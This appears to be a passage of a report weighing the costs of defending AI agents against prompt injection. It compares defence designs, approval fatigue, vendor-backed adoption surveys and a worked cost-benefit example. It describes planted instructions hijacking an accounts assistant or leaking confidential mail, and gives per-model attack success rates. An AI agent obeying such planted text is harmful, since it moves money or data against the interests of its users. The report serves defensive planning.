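The work a company must do to set up a defence depends on the design. Progent can work as a proxy, where the company points its existing agent at Progent's address instead of the model's and the tools' addresses. This needs no change to the agent's code, but it misses any tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those by adding a few lines of code to the agent. CaMeL needs a rewritten agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and FIDES needs its own planning component.

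Labelling data also takes work. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues wrapped the tools in code that labels each field of a result as the agent reads it, and tuned the model's instructions by hand. RTBAS requires the developer to supply the labels and the policy. An accounts department with one mailbox and one payment system might finish this quickly, but a company with hundreds of tools would have to keep doing it, because each new tool adds fields and any change to a tool can make an old label wrong.

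Permissions also need upkeep. Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, describes "authority drift", in which an agent gains access as developers connect it to new tools and nobody reviews its total access. A list of permissions made on the first day may differ greatly from what the agent can reach six months later.

Agyn, the open-source zero-trust platform, gives some idea of the infrastructure a full design needs. It runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, and needs two data stores, a private network that gives every agent its own identity, and a separate permissions service. Benkovich and Valkov provide a single command that sets up the platform, and shutting down idle agents saves computing, but they give no measurements of running cost or start-up time. The added expense may be modest for a firm that already uses Kubernetes, while a firm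 that doesn't would probably spend more on people who understand Kubernetes than on machines.

### People's time

Approvals can easily cost more than tokens. If the manager, at £30 an hour, spends one minute approving each of the twenty invoices, the monthly run costs £10 in the manager's time. Requiring approval only for large payments and payments to unfamiliar accounts might reduce that to £1.

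Better labels can also reduce how often a system asks for the user's consent. The RTBAS paper introduces 37 test cases about shopping, flights and payments between friends, with the tool calls that needed consent marked by hand. A system that asked about every call with private data in its context asked needlessly in 11 cases. RTBAS did so in three cases with the language model and in six with the classifier. But each version also failed to ask in four cases where it should have, so the user gave up some control in return for fewer interruptions.

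Every unnecessary question makes the user more likely to stop reading the useful ones. RTBAS's test did not measure this effect, because its developers decided the right answer in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a tired reviewer, but they guessed the reviewer's rates of attention. Neither study involved observing people at work, so neither is evidence of how often a real manager approves a request without reading it.

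A company can test fairly cheaply whether the manager's approval does any good, without waiting for a real attempt at theft. The gateway can record how long each request stays open before the manager answers it. Two seconds is too short to compare two account numbers. The company can also send the manager occasional false requests, through a payment tool that will not carry them out, and count how many the manager approves.

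### How far organisations have got

Independent evidence on adoption is scarcer than evidence from companies that sell security products. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendor marketing, and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let an organisation trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Their conclusion is about published accounts, so it may miss companies that have good controls but haven't published details of them.

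Two surveys from 2026 give percentages, and Netskope, which sells products for controlling AI use, was behind both. The first is Netskope's own survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that 62% of organisations apply zero trust to AI in some form. It also gives four figures for what an organisation can do once an agent starts a harmful action:

| Answer | Share |
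|---|---|
| Stop the action before it completes | 9% |
| Block some actions but not all | 24% |
| Find the action in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| See nothing of what agents do | 32% |

The four percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to be answers to a single question. Raconteur concludes that 91% of organisations cannot stop an agent before it acts. That is too strong, because the 24% in the second row can stop some actions, but two thirds of those surveyed apparently could not block anything. Raconteur doesn't give the wording of the question, and its article ends by directing readers to Netskope's website.

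The second survey, which the research firm Market Connections ran in May 2026 and Netskope sponsored, covers 275 IT and security leaders in US federal civilian and defence agencies. Kovalsky reports that 11% had AI fully integrated into their zero-trust design and that 24% had high or complete visibility of the automated connections through which agents act. Most (78%) agreed that organisations should manage agents within zero trust like anything else on the network.

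The 62% and the 11% can both be true because the 62% counts any use of zero trust for AI, while the 11% counts only full integration, and the figures come from different groups of people. A company that gives its agent a certificate and checks nothing else could be counted in the 62%. Netskope benefits if readers conclude that most organisations are badly exposed, but the answers are plausible because few agent frameworks check the values in a tool call by default.

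### When a defence pays for itself

A defence is worth buying, on average, if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. If attackers make *n* attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, and the defence prevents a share *r* of the losses at a yearly cost *C*, the condition is

n × p × L × r > C

Suppose a company runs two agents. One summarises trade news and has no access to private data. The other is the accounts assistant. The comparison uses these assumptions, most of them invented for the example:

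- Each agent reads 100 hostile texts a month, or 1,200 a year.
- Each text succeeds with a probability of 0.07%, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's tests. That makes 0.84 successes a year.
- A hijacked news agent costs £200, for the time lost to a bad summary. A hijacked accounts assistant costs £20,000, the most that its token allows.
- Comparing account numbers with the supplier record costs £1,000 a year and prevents 80% of the assistant's losses.
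- A full design, which includes that comparison, costs £10,000 a year for either agent and prevents 90%.

| | News agent | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss with no defence | £168 | £16,800 |
| Saved by the account comparison, for £1,000 | Does not apply | £13,440 |
| Saved by the full design, for £10,000 | £151 | £15,120 |

The full design costs more than it saves for the news agent. For the accounts assistant, it produces a net saving of £5,120, but the account comparison alone produces a net saving of £12,440. Upgrading from the comparison to the full design costs another £9,000 and saves only another £1,680. With these numbers, the extra spending is worthwhile only if a single attack could cost more than about £107,000.

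The answer depends on the model. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeed within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 0.59% per attempt if the attempts are independent. At that rate, the assistant would suffer about seven successful attacks a year, and the extra £9,000 would save about £14,000. This calculation exaggerates the benefit, because a real company would surely switch the assistant off after the first loss. But it shows why a small firm with a weaker model may have more reason to buy the full design.

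The calculation also leaves out attack B, the false account number. Including it would further strengthen the case for the account comparison. Averages matter less to a company that could not survive losing £20,000. Such a company might sensibly pay for more protection than the formula justifies, or lower the limit on the assistant's token, which requires only a few more approvals.

Running the news agent without the full design is cheap only while the agent stays as described. If someone connects it to the company's mailbox and lets it open web addresses, a planted instruction could send confidential mail to a stranger, as EchoLeak could in Microsoft's assistant. The full design would pay for itself if a successful attack cost about £13,000, and one leaked customer list could cost more than that. Removing either the mailbox or the web access would cost less than the full design.
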